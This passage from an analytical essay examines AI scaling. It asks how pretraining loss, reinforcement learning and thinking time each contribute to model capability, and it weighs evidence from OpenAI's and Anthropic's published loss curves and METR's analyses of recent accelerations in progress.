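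Forecasts of task scores can improve by using more than the average loss. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network to predict a language model's scores from its losses on individual tokens and its accuracy so far. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the usual S-shaped curves. Even an error of 3.56 points is small enough for many purposes, so a task without a neat scaling curve may still be predictable. But the network extrapolates from existing scores, so it is less useful for abilities that no model has shown yet.

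Michaud and colleagues suggest that if researchers could estimate how often a skill would help to predict the training text, they could work out roughly when a model would learn it. However, their method of finding skills took so much computation that they used it only on the smallest Pythia model, which has 19 million parameters. It also starts from tokens that the model already predicts well, so it can't identify a skill that the model lacks. Even a forecaster who knew next year's loss exactly couldn't reliably tell which new abilities would come with it.

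## Separating pretraining from reinforcement learning and thinking time

Pretraining loss also doesn't reflect what developers do to a model after pretraining. Reinforcement learning (RL) and longer reasoning have added a great deal of capability since 2024. The scaling laws for loss cover only the part of a gain that comes from a better base model, meaning the model at the end of pretraining.

### The same loss, 22 points apart

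One way to isolate that part is to compare models whose base models have the same loss. Kaplan made this comparison in the December 2026 post that published Anthropic's loss curve. The figures below come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post. The scores are on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
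|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, yet o3 scores 22 points higher. Epoch AI's own index puts o3 at 147, which hardly changes the comparison. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower.

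The table also allows a rough estimate of pretraining's share of the gain. GPT-4.5's loss is 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and its score is 10 points higher. At that rate, the 0.002 drop in loss from GPT-4o to o3 would explain about 0.7 of the 22 points between them. The rate is uncertain because GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o may also differ in their later training. Even at five times that rate, though, pretraining would explain less than 4 points.

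Anthropic's models show a similar pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same loss, but they score 130, 133 and 140.

### Why the loss stays the same

RL might raise a model's success rate on one kind of algebra problem from 5% to 80%. The base model's loss doesn't change, because the developer measured it before RL began. Measuring the finished model's loss wouldn't capture the gain either, since RL rewards correct answers rather than accurate prediction of other people's text.

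Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the result, for example by comparing a number with an answer key or running a program against tests.

Longer reasoning doesn't change the model's parameters. A model that can't multiply 17 by 24 in one go may write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, then add the two. Each line becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can solve a hard problem as a series of easy ones. OpenAI states that such reasoning doesn't lower a model's loss, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

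We can separate the effect of RL from that of thinking time by comparing models that write equally long answers. Ord compared Claude 3.6 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model that Anthropic probably built on 3.6, on a mathematics benchmark. At equal length, 3.7 was only slightly better. Most of its advantage came from writing answers about 30 times as long.

But Anthropic could not necessarily have got the same result by letting the older model write more. Ord argues that RL taught the model to use a long chain of reasoning well. If so, most of the gain needed both RL and the extra tokens, so no calculation can divide it cleanly between them.

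### What the o1 charts show

OpenAI launched o1 in September 2024 with two charts of its accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics exam. One plots accuracy against the compute used for RL, and the other plots it against the compute used for thinking. Both charts show compute on a logarithmic axis, and the points lie close to a straight line, so accuracy rose by roughly the same amount each time either kind of compute doubled.

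In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Ord compares the slopes of the two lines, each covering a 100-fold increase in compute. Extra thinking raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points per tenfold increase, while extra RL raised it from about 33% to 66%, or 16.5 points per tenfold increase. Ord treats the second slope as half the first, so RL needs twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain. By that estimate, going from 20% to 80% takes 10,000 times as much RL, compared with 100 times as much thinking.

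In a chart from the launch of o3, which extends the RL line, accuracy on another version of the exam rose from about 26% to 88% as RL compute increased 10,000-fold. Judging by the two RL charts, going from 20% to 80% takes between 4,000 and 11,000 times as much compute, depending on the chart and on whether we measure accuracy in percentages or log-odds. Ord's round number is therefore reasonable for this exam.

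The same rule implies that ten times the RL compute helps about as much as using three times as many tokens. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much RL as o1, and o3 matched o1's scores with about a third of the tokens. GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3 on a software benchmark and a science benchmark. Ord infers that GPT-5 may have had ten times as much RL as o3, but OpenAI hasn't published the figure, so this is weaker evidence than the charts.

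### How Ord gets to a million

Ord then compares RL with pretraining. Two earlier estimates, one from Andy Jones's research on board games and one from Epoch AI, suggest that increasing training compute 100-fold improves performance about as much as increasing inference compute 1,000-fold. RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference for the same gain, so it would need six where inference needs three. By this calculation, RL compute would have to grow a million-fold to match a 100-fold increase in pretraining compute, which Ord takes as roughly the step from one GPT model to the next.

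RL could still be worth scaling because it started with so little compute. The table shows how total training compute changes if pretraining compute stays fixed.

| RL compute relative to pretraining | Total training compute (pretraining = 1) | Growth in total from previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09× |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8× |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5× |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2× |

Each row has ten times as much RL as the one before, so each should bring a similar gain. The early gains take almost no extra compute, while the last takes nearly ten times as much as everything before it.

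An xAI chart from July 2025 suggested that Grok 4 had already reached the third row. Another million-fold increase would multiply total training compute by about 500,000, which Ord rounds to a million. Ord compares this to replacing every chip in Grok 4's data centre with five whole data centres, then training until they had used as much electricity as the world uses in five years.

Ord concluded that another tenfold increase in RL might bring one more jump in reasoning, but that cheap gains would then end. A later version, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, allows for "another jump or two" from 10 or 100 times as much RL.

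Evidence from 2025 is consistent with modest returns to RL compute. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reports having thought that much larger RL runs might bring METR's time horizon to eight hours by that August. Progress did speed up, with the horizon's doubling time falling to about 135 days, from 185 in 2024 and 210 historically, but there was no very large jump.

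Newer evidence has weakened another of Ord's premises, that pretraining scaling had stalled and left longer thinking as the only way to keep turning compute into capability. OpenAI's loss has since fallen much faster than before, and Raschka takes the data as confirmation that pretraining isn't plateauing. Better methods may explain some of that fall, so it doesn't prove that developers scaled up compute successfully. But it does mean that progress could continue even if RL reaches a limit.

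### Objections to the million-fold estimate

One objection in the comments on the essay was that RL raises the best score a model can reach, however long it thinks. GPT-5 with a huge thinking budget is much better than GPT-4 with the same budget, so more tokens can't always substitute for RL. Ord replied that the main benefit of RL is still that it makes longer reasoning useful, and that developers must pay for this reasoning every time someone uses the model.

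Another reader pointed out that Ord's explanation of why RL scales badly is incomplete. Ord had argued that the cause is how little information RL receives per operation, less than a ten-thousandth as much as pretraining. But if RL were less efficient by a constant factor of 10,000, the line on a logarithmic chart would only shift to the right. For the line to be less steep, RL has to become less efficient as training goes on.

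Longer answers could have this effect. When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model, the average answer grew steadily from about 500 to 9,000 tokens. If length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps. A developer that uses 100 times as much compute then gets only ten times as many steps, which halves the slope. Ord accepted that this was a better explanation. Developers might reduce the effect by limiting the length of answers during training.

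The same reader guessed that to match a given increase in pretraining, RL would have to grow by that increase raised to the power of 1.5 to 2, rather than the power of 3 implied by Ord's estimate. Matching a 100-fold increase in pretraining would then take 1,000 to 10,000 times as much RL, which is still a lot, but far less than the million times on Ord's estimate.

The conversion from training compute to inference compute is the weakest part of Ord's argument. If 100 times the training compute were worth only 100 times the inference compute, the estimate for RL would fall from a million-fold to 10,000-fold. It's also unclear whether the same conversion applies to all abilities. For example, RL can teach a model to operate a particular piece of software, which it might never learn from more web text. The slope on the exam is therefore much better evidence than the million-fold figure.

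### RL curves that level off

A percentage score can't follow a straight line forever, and Ord notes that the o1 lines are presumably the middle of an S-curve. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted such curves to experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, meaning hours of work by a single AI chip. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that its authors have since updated, gives the formula:

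R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the average reward, such as the share of problems solved, and R₀ is its value before RL. A is the ceiling, C is the RL compute, and C_mid is the compute that delivers half the possible gain. B sets how steeply the curve rises.

Suppose a model starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 80% and reaches the halfway point at 1,000 units of compute, with B equal to 1.

| RL compute (units) | Score | Points gained |
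|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25.5% | |
| 1,000 | 50.0% | 24.5 |
| 10,000 | 74.5% | 24.5 |
| 100,000 | 79.4% | 4.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 79.9% | 0.5 |

Someone who saw only the first three scores in a run like this might draw a straight line through them and expect nearly 100% at the next step. So Ord's straight line can be too optimistic for a fixed model and set of problems.

Khatri and colleagues tested their method by fitting curves to the early part of long runs. The predictions closely matched the later results, including in a 100,000-GPU-hour run on a model with 8 billion parameters. Scores on the 2024 AIME, which wasn't part of the training, also improved steadily.

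Developers can raise the ceiling, however. According to the survey, longer answers and larger batches of attempts did so, although learning was slower at first. Model size mattered most, and a larger mixture-of-experts model overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute. This supports Pachocki's view that later methods are mostly "harnessing" what pretraining produces. It also makes the gains from pretraining and RL harder to separate, because better pretraining can make the same RL more productive.

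RL can keep improving a model after gains on one set of problems level off. A model that has learned everything it can from school mathematics, for example, may still learn from research problems, and each new set can start another S-curve. We can't predict from the fits how long developers will keep finding useful new sets. Later research has also looked at how to use RL compute well. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) is about scaling the compute used for sampling, which produces the attempts that the model learns from.

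### How fast models improve at a fixed loss

The comparison of GPT-4o and o3 covers a single developer during the switch to reasoning models. Vladimir Ivanov measured a broader trend in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (November 2026). The study covers 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov measured the loss of each base model on text published after all the models' training data ended, adjusted for differences in how they split text into tokens, and fitted

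ECI = a + b × loss + c × release date

The coefficient c, the yearly gain for models with the same loss, was 6.9 points (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models gained 13.3 points a year, so progress at a fixed loss was 52% as fast as progress at the open-weight frontier (95% interval 35% to 75%). The equation explained 90% of the variation in scores.

Ord criticised OpenAI for measuring loss on code, since newer models train more heavily on code and their loss might fall for that reason alone. Ivanov repeated the calculation with web pages, code and a mixture of other texts, and the main result barely changed. This makes the criticism less worrying for the open models, but Ivanov's check doesn't cover OpenAI's own data.

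The 6.9 points reflect more than RL, because the release date stands in for everything that improved over time without lowering the loss, including longer thinking, training on stronger models' answers and closer attention to the skills that benchmarks test. Nineteen models are too few to show whether the yearly gain is shrinking. Restricting the sample to one laboratory changed the estimate more than other checks did, but the new estimate stayed within the error bars. Ivanov excluded DeepSeek V4 Pro because it was too large for the available machine, and doubts whether the result applies to closed models.

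By comparison, OpenAI took only 11 months to gain the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3. Part of the difference may be that every model in Ivanov's sample already reasons at length, so the 6.9 points exclude the initial gain from learning to do so. If so, the introduction of reasoning was partly a one-time jump, followed by slower but continuing gains.

Pachocki proposed a cap on loss to pace AI development. Ivanov concludes that such a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result carries over to closed models. The slowdown might be smaller, since a cap would push developers to put more effort into RL.

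### Did progress speed up once or twice?

The ECI's trend line became steeper in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. METR's report on Anthropic found a second acceleration there after October 2025. If the second came from the same source as the first, it may be weak evidence about future speed-ups.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued for this in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* in November 2026 by looking at each laboratory's trend separately. Only OpenAI sped up in 2024, and it pulled so far ahead that its trend became the industry's. Anthropic's models kept improving at their old pace until late 2025, then also began improving about twice as fast. Anthropic had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either company sped up, so after its own doubling it caught up and took the lead. Each company's pace doubled once, so the frontier never reached four times its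 original pace. nostalgebraist suggests that both doublings may come from large-scale RL, which Anthropic adopted later.

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, in February 2025, months before the company's trend changed. The argument therefore holds only if Anthropic started using RL well before scaling it up enough to change the trend. That is plausible, but the public data don't show how much compute Anthropic used for RL.

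The rival explanation is that AI agents sped up Anthropic's own research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra reports METR's view that AI automation probably accounts for the large majority of the continued faster progress. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons, so outsiders can't check them.

Cotra also estimates how much help from AI it would take to double the rate of AI progress. If better algorithms normally account for half of progress and compute keeps growing as before, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast. If they account for two-thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, tripling the rate of improvement with the same computing power takes nine times the labour. Cotra estimates that four to nine times the labour would be needed,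 rising to perhaps ten as the easy ideas run out. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

The two figures agree well, but the calculation assumes that AI caused the doubling. If RL caused it, researchers needn't have become ten times as productive. Earlier in 2026, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough for a large acceleration.

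The timing is evidence against AI agents having caused the first break. Popst, commenting on the Alignment Forum, points out that the ECI accelerated at least 18 months before coding tools gave researchers much help. Agents could still have caused the second break, since they were far better by then. Popst also thinks the ECI's acceleration may be temporary, because the laboratories are scaling up expensive methods from very low starting points.

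OpenAI offers another comparison, because its researchers also use capable agents. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) notes that the researchers' token use grew about tenfold after July 2026, while the number of experiments per researcher nearly levelled off. One would expect more growth in experiments if agents had transformed research. But a shortage of chips could also limit the number of experiments, and agents might still help researchers choose better ones.

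A larger model could explain part of Anthropic's acceleration too. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's chart with a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, and this fitted the data quite well. METR had argued against a jump alone, but a jump combined with a smaller acceleration is harder to rule out.

RL can't directly explain why OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling faster in early 2026. *gw's Shortform* (2026) suggests that OpenAI fixed long-standing problems with pretraining, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and then used computing power it had been unable to exploit. If so, much of this acceleration would also be temporary.

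### Telling one-time gains from lasting ones

Suppose each tenfold increase in RL compute adds 5 points to a model's ECI score. A developer that raises RL from 1% of pretraining compute to 100% in a year gains 10 points. After that, RL can't grow much faster than the developer's total compute. If the total grows fivefold a year, RL adds only 3.5 points a year on top of the 10 already gained.

The most useful missing figure is therefore the compute each laboratory uses for RL. If progress stays fast for several years after RL compute has caught up with pretraining compute, RL's low starting point can't be the main explanation. Better RL methods, new training tasks or automated research would be more likely causes. Publishing scores at equal thinking budgets would also show whether newer models are better or just use more thinking time.

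The explanations also lead to different predictions about other companies. If agents are speeding up research, companies that adopt equally good agents should speed up at around the same time, regardless of how far they have scaled RL, and their progress should accelerate again as the agents improve. If RL is the cause, each company should speed up when it scales RL and slow down when further increases become expensive.

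Anthropic's fast pace continued into late 2026. *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (Lifland, 2026) reports that Kaplan's December post mentions an internal model with an AECI score of 186.3, compared with 179.4 for the best public model. A commenter in the same thread calculated that Anthropic's recent pace would have led to about 185 by mid-November. The new score is close to that trend and shows no sign of a slowdown or further acceleration.

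A laboratory such as Anthropic or OpenAI could test the RL explanation more directly by applying its 2024 and 2026 RL methods separately to the same older base model, with equal compute and equally long answers. If the newer methods produced a much better model, the laboratory would have learned to do RL better as well as to do more of it. Repeating the test with its 2025 methods would show whether those improvements were slowing.

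## Checking the account against the laboratories' loss curves

The estimates so far predict that reducible loss should fall by 27% to 31% a year if training compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve at the measured pace. If a laboratory's methods improve at that pace but it uses no more compute, the loss should fall by about 7% a year. Outsiders could not check these predictions against the leading models until late 2026, when OpenAI and then Anthropic published their loss curves.

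### Four years of OpenAI's losses

Pachocki published the losses of 13 base models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own source code. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* explains that OpenAI chose its internal code because it keeps that code out of the training data. Models trained on much of the internet have often seen benchmark questions or close variants of them, so a better benchmark score may only show better memory.

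The table combines the losses in 自由時報's *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026), a Taiwanese newspaper report, with the abilities listed in KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026).

| Loss | Model | Abilities that OpenAI associates with this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.986 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation, the basis of the first ChatGPT |
| 0.913 | GPT-4 | Useful step-by-step reasoning, the starting point for o1 and its successors |
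| Below 0.80 | Recent models | Large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.761 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems, at about 0.76 |
| 0.732 | Unreleased model | None listed |
| 0.68–0.70 | None yet | Further transformative abilities of an unknown kind |

When OpenAI's staff switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions to long-standing problems began to appear one after another in a single Slack thread. Pachocki can't say what will appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, and thinks perhaps nobody is testing for it yet.

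These losses are much lower than those in the Chinchilla experiments because code is more predictable than ordinary text. GPT-3.5's perplexity, the number of equally likely tokens it was effectively choosing between, was about 2.7, and GPT-6.2 Astra's is about 2.1. Both models' losses are far below the Chinchilla loss floor of 1.69, so we can't use that floor to estimate the one for OpenAI's code.

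From GPT-3.5, a chatbot, to GPT-6.2 Astra, a system that solves open problems in mathematics, the loss fell by only 23% in about four years. But the improvement compounds over a passage, so the later model assigns a typical 100 tokens of this code a probability e^22.5, or about six billion, times as high as the earlier model did.

The link between particular losses and particular abilities is weaker than the table suggests. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's observation that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which losses. OpenAI matched them up afterwards. The models also differ in more than their loss. GPT-4o and o3 both have losses of about 0.90, yet o3 can solve many problems that GPT-4o can't. Cybersecurity and mathematics, which OpenAI links to losses below 0.80, are also fields where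 a computer can often check the answer and reinforcement learning works well. A model with a loss of 0.76 but only the post-training methods of 2023 might not have solved any open problems.

### A break in February 2026

Cotra and Denain, with their METR colleague Tom Cunningham, fitted two straight lines to the losses, joined at the date that gave the best fit. They left out the unreleased model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR puts the speedup at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

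The range is wide partly because the steep segment covers only about nine months. GPT-4.5 reached a loss of 0.876 in February 2025, but OpenAI then went back to base models with higher losses, and Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5. Some of the fall in 2026 therefore only returned the loss to a level OpenAI had already reached a year earlier. If we count only GPT-4, GPT-4.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by 0.019 a year up to GPT-4.5 and by 0.066 a year after it. That is an acceleration of about 3.4 times, starting in 2025.

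Even the smaller figure is surprising, because a scaling law predicts that the fall should slow down. Exponential growth in compute removes a constant percentage of the reducible loss each year. Suppose the reducible loss is 0.40 and falls by 30% a year. It drops by 0.12 in the first year, 0.084 in the second and 0.059 in the third, even though compute keeps growing at the same rate. On a chart of loss against date, the curve should flatten. To keep it straight, a laboratory would have to increase its effective compute by a larger factor every year, and to make it steeper, that factor would have to grow much faster.

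### How much compute is behind the fall?

We can't tell from a loss curve alone whether scaling is impressive, because that depends on the irreducible loss, the floor below which loss can't fall. Close to the floor, a small improvement in loss could correspond to a large jump in ability. KIberblick lists the fact that this floor is unknown among the weaknesses that Pachocki acknowledges.

As an illustration, suppose that the Chinchilla exponent of 0.154 applies to OpenAI's code. Between GPT-4 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell from 0.91 to 0.76. If the irreducible loss is 0.50, the reducible loss fell from 0.41 to 0.26, and the effective compute must have grown by

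(0.41/0.26)^(1/0.154) ≈ 20 times

If the irreducible loss is 0.65, the reducible loss fell from 0.26 to 0.11, which takes about 270 times the effective compute. Nobody has published the real irreducible loss, so 0.65 is an assumption, and both reducible losses depend on it. The table repeats the calculation with two other values for the irreducible loss and two other exponents from the fits discussed earlier.

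| Assumed irreducible loss | Growth in effective compute, exponent 0.154 (2022 fit) | Exponent 0.178 (2024 refit) | Exponent 0.100 (2025 AdamW fit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 20× | 13× | 95× |
| 0.60 | 75× | 40× | 750× |
| 0.65 | 270× | 125× | 5,400× |
| 0.70 | 3,500× | 1,100× | 280,000× |

The same two points on OpenAI's chart are thus compatible with anything from a 13-fold to a 280,000-fold increase in compute. To judge whether the fall in loss is impressive for the compute it took, a reader needs to know the floor, the exponent and how much compute was actually used.

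In the first half of the curve, before February 2026, the loss fell by 0.022 a year from about 0.90. That removed 5% of the reducible loss each year if the floor is 0.50, or 9% if it is 0.65, which is close to the 7% expected from a laboratory that improves its methods but doesn't add compute. With the 2022 exponent, this corresponds to effective compute growing only 1.4 to 1.8 times larger each year, which better algorithms alone could supply.

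After February the loss fell faster than predicted. Counting back from GPT-6.2 Astra at METR's rate gives a starting loss of about 0.88. The fall to 0.76 over nine months removed 32% of the reducible loss with the lower floor and 52% with the higher one, whereas steady growth should have removed 21% to 24%. Effective compute therefore grew about 12-fold with the lower floor or about 120-fold with the higher one, compared with the five- or sixfold growth expected from the trends.

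From GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the same trends would have multiplied effective compute by 2,000 to 6,600. With the 2022 exponent, that would fit the losses only if the floor were 0.69 to 0.71. Pachocki expects models to reach 0.68 to 0.70, so the floor is presumably lower, in which case OpenAI's pretraining is still behind the trend. But this conclusion depends on the exponent, and no one has published one for this code. With an exponent of 0.100, a floor of 0.63 to 0.65 would put OpenAI on trend.

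### A pause in scaling, then a catch-up

In response to METR's analysis, gw objects that a slow start and fast finish are what one would expect if OpenAI stopped scaling up pretraining for a while and then resumed. According to gw, it is widely known that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman then described a model code-named Spud as the result of two years of research coming together. Spud dates from about March 2026, close to the date of METR's break.

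gw guesses from the labels on OpenAI's chart that about five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra's base model. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months, so OpenAI had time to scale up again, perhaps in overlapping steps. gw calls this further scale-up "the null hypothesis to beat", though not a certainty, and thinks METR was wrong to leave it out.

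The arithmetic supports gw. If OpenAI's pretraining compute had stayed flat for two years while the industry's largest runs grew fivefold a year, OpenAI would have fallen behind by a factor of 25. Catching up in nine months, on top of normal growth of five or six times, would have raised effective compute by 125 to 150 times. This is slightly more than the losses imply with a floor of 0.65 and far more than with a floor of 0.50, so no new source of progress is needed to explain the speed.

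GPT-4.5 is evidence against a complete stall, since OpenAI trained it during those two years and it was a much larger model with a clearly lower loss. But the company soon moved to withdraw it and kept building its reasoning models on bases with a loss of about 0.90. "Stall" therefore describes the base models behind OpenAI's main products better than everything the company trained. Mowshowitz likewise sees hardly any gain from pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and thinks the improvement began with GPT-5.3.

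Better algorithms are part of gw's explanation, since two years of research would include many of them, but they could account for more of the fall than gw suggests. A method that improved the exponent would make each tenfold increase in compute lower the loss by more. On the chart, this would look the same as a larger training run, because both lower the loss. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the compute used for each of the 13 models. If GPT-6.2 Astra took 100 times as much as GPT-5.2, compute would be the main cause, while a fivefold increase would mean OpenAI had found much better methods.

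A third possibility is that AI agents did much of the research. But according to 自由時報, Pachocki attributes OpenAI's progress in 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and describes automation as a smaller part of it. This statement is more credible because Pachocki has seen evidence that outsiders lack, and because crediting automation with more of the progress would have supported the post's warning that AI could soon speed up research on pretraining. The contribution from agents could still be growing, which could keep the loss falling quickly after the catch-up is over.

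### Could the measurement create the break?

Ord has suggested that the shape of OpenAI's curve may be an artefact of how the company measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible. He also describes a concern that the chart may not correct for the change OpenAI made between GPT-4 and GPT-4o to its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

Suppose the newer tokenizer splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens. Each token then covers more text and is harder to predict, so an equally good model has a loss per token about 5% higher. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be about 0.86 on GPT-4's scale, and the real improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4o would be about 0.05 instead of the 0.01 shown on the chart.

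An error like this would make the early part of the curve too flat. With the invented figure of 5%, correcting it would reduce METR's ratio from about seven to about four. The break would remain, because the models from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 would still have similar losses and the later ones would still be much better. Only another tokenizer change in 2026, to shorter tokens, could produce a false drop in loss at the point of the break.

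OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of code is small. This matters less than it would in an opinion poll because every model predicts the same text, so an unusually difficult file raises all 13 losses and has little effect on the differences between them. The more serious risk is that the sample is atypical and a model can improve on OpenAI's code much faster than on anything else.

Ord's other criticism is that newer models train on more code. A rough calculation with the Chinchilla formula shows how much this could affect the loss. Suppose a developer raises the share of code from 10% to 30% of the training data without changing the total, and suppose that only code helps a model predict code. Tripling the code multiplies its data term by 3^−0.28, a cut of about 26%. The amount of other text falls by more than a fifth, which raises its data term by about 7%. Measured by loss, the model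 would be considerably better at predicting code and slightly worse at predicting prose.

In reality the two kinds of text help each other, so the effect is probably smaller. Some of it would also be real progress, since a model that programs better is valuable regardless of how well it writes prose. Raschka lists the share of code in the training data among the unglamorous choices that may still bring gains. But Ord's point would matter a great deal to anyone who reads the curve as a measure of general intelligence.

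Ivanov's study of open-weight models is the best available check, and its main result hardly depended on the kind of text. Losses on web pages, code and miscellaneous material were strongly correlated, so a model that predicted code well usually predicted other text well too. However, each of those groups combined three collections. Correlations between individual collections were sometimes weaker, and OpenAI's chart uses a single collection.

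The timing is a better reason to doubt that code explains the break. A gradual shift towards code since 2023 would have lowered the loss every year. To produce a sudden change in February 2026, OpenAI would have had to increase the share of code sharply at about that date. It might have done so, perhaps as part of the overhaul gw describes, but nothing published shows that it did.

OpenAI could test this by reporting losses on many kinds of text. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built the Paloma benchmark because researchers often measured loss on one body of text and assumed that the result carried over to others. Paloma measures how well a model predicts text from 546 domains of English and code, from programming languages to individual Reddit forums. If the losses on forums and news fell as steeply in 2026 as the loss on code, Ord's objection would be much weaker.

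### Anthropic's curve bends less

Kaplan published Anthropic's pretraining losses on 4 December 2026, less than two weeks after OpenAI's post. METR then updated its analysis. Techkoll reports that METR found Anthropic's loss also seemed to fall faster in 2026, though the change was less marked than OpenAI's. This may be partly because OpenAI's loss had been fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's had continued to fall.

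The two companies used different text, so the curves don't show which has the better base model. A loss of 0.80 on one company's data might be harder to reach than 0.70 on the other's. The shapes of the curves are easier to compare, although they also depend on how close each loss is to the lowest achievable on that company's data.

Anthropic's milder change fits gw's explanation well, because a company that had kept scaling up would have had less to catch up on. The change is harder to reconcile with the idea that AI agents caused OpenAI's break. Anthropic also has very capable agents and uses them heavily, so if agents had suddenly made pretraining research several times as productive, both curves should have bent sharply. Anthropic's smaller acceleration is still unexplained, and agents, larger training runs or better data could each have caused it.

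Both laboratories published their curves as part of a debate about slowing AI development. Pachocki's proposed cap on loss would stay in place until developers reached a named milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Lorica reports that Anthropic is concerned about the incentive to rely more on reinforcement learning, and also worries that companies could use the wait to find better ways to train.

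### Why capability scores show no matching break

If OpenAI's base models began improving several times as fast, we would expect test scores to start rising faster too. METR looked for such a change in two indexes that combine test scores, the ECI and its own MCI, and found none.

The size of the mismatch depends on how many ECI points a given fall in loss should add. GPT-4.5 had a loss 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and scored 10 points higher on Anthropic's version of the ECI. At that rate, a fall of 0.156 a year would add about 56 points a year, four times the 14 points a year by which the record ECI score has been rising. The rate must therefore be far too high for the models of 2026, perhaps because some of GPT-4.5's 10 points came from improvements in the later stages of training.

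METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed a reason for the mismatch in a research note on 5 December. Techkoll's summary includes METR's warning that such notes get less review than its reports and don't necessarily represent the organisation's view. The researchers suggest that models also differ in an ability that pretraining loss doesn't measure, which is how well they use a large number of output tokens. A model that can plan, check its work and recover from mistakes gains a great deal from writing at length, while another with the same loss may ramble or repeat itself. The ECI and MCI let models use many tokens, so they reward this ability as well as the one that pretraining loss measures.

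At OpenAI, the balance between gains from pretraining and gains from better use of tokens has changed over time. Suppose that in 2025 better pretrained base models added 2 points to OpenAI's score and better use of tokens added 12, and that in 2026 the figures were 9 and 5. The score would rise by 14 points in both years, although the contribution from pretraining had more than quadrupled.

This requires one source of progress to slow down just as the other sped up. That would not be entirely a coincidence, because pretraining and reasoning compete for the same chips and researchers. A company that concentrated on reasoning in 2024 and 2025 would have had fewer of both for pretraining, and moving them back would speed up progress from pretraining and slow down progress from reasoning. It would still take some luck for the total to stay on a straight line.

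Since 2024, nostalgebraist's separate trend for OpenAI has been roughly straight. The data are sparse and noisy enough to hide a modest change, but probably not a sevenfold one. This counts against the simpler explanation that the overall ECI trend missed faster progress at OpenAI. It could have done so because the record belongs to whichever company is ahead, and Claude Fable 5 set a record in June 2026.

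Anthropic's capability scores began rising about twice as fast in late 2025, while its loss shows only a mild change. OpenAI's loss changed sharply without a comparable change in its scores. A forecaster who had only the loss curves would have wrongly expected the larger jump in capability at OpenAI.

Researchers can test METR's proposal by giving OpenAI's past models the same questions with a strict limit on answer length. If the proposal is right, scores for short answers should have risen slowly until early 2026 and quickly afterwards, matching the pace at which the loss improved. The advantage from longer answers should have grown fastest in the years when the loss barely moved.

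## Working out whether progress was bought with more spending per task

If part of a model's ability lies in making good use of many tokens, a better score may also cost more. One way to test this is to compare how fast the cost of running the best model on a task grows with how fast the length of task it can complete grows. If the cost grows faster, part of the measured progress comes from extra spending.

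### Three costs that can move apart

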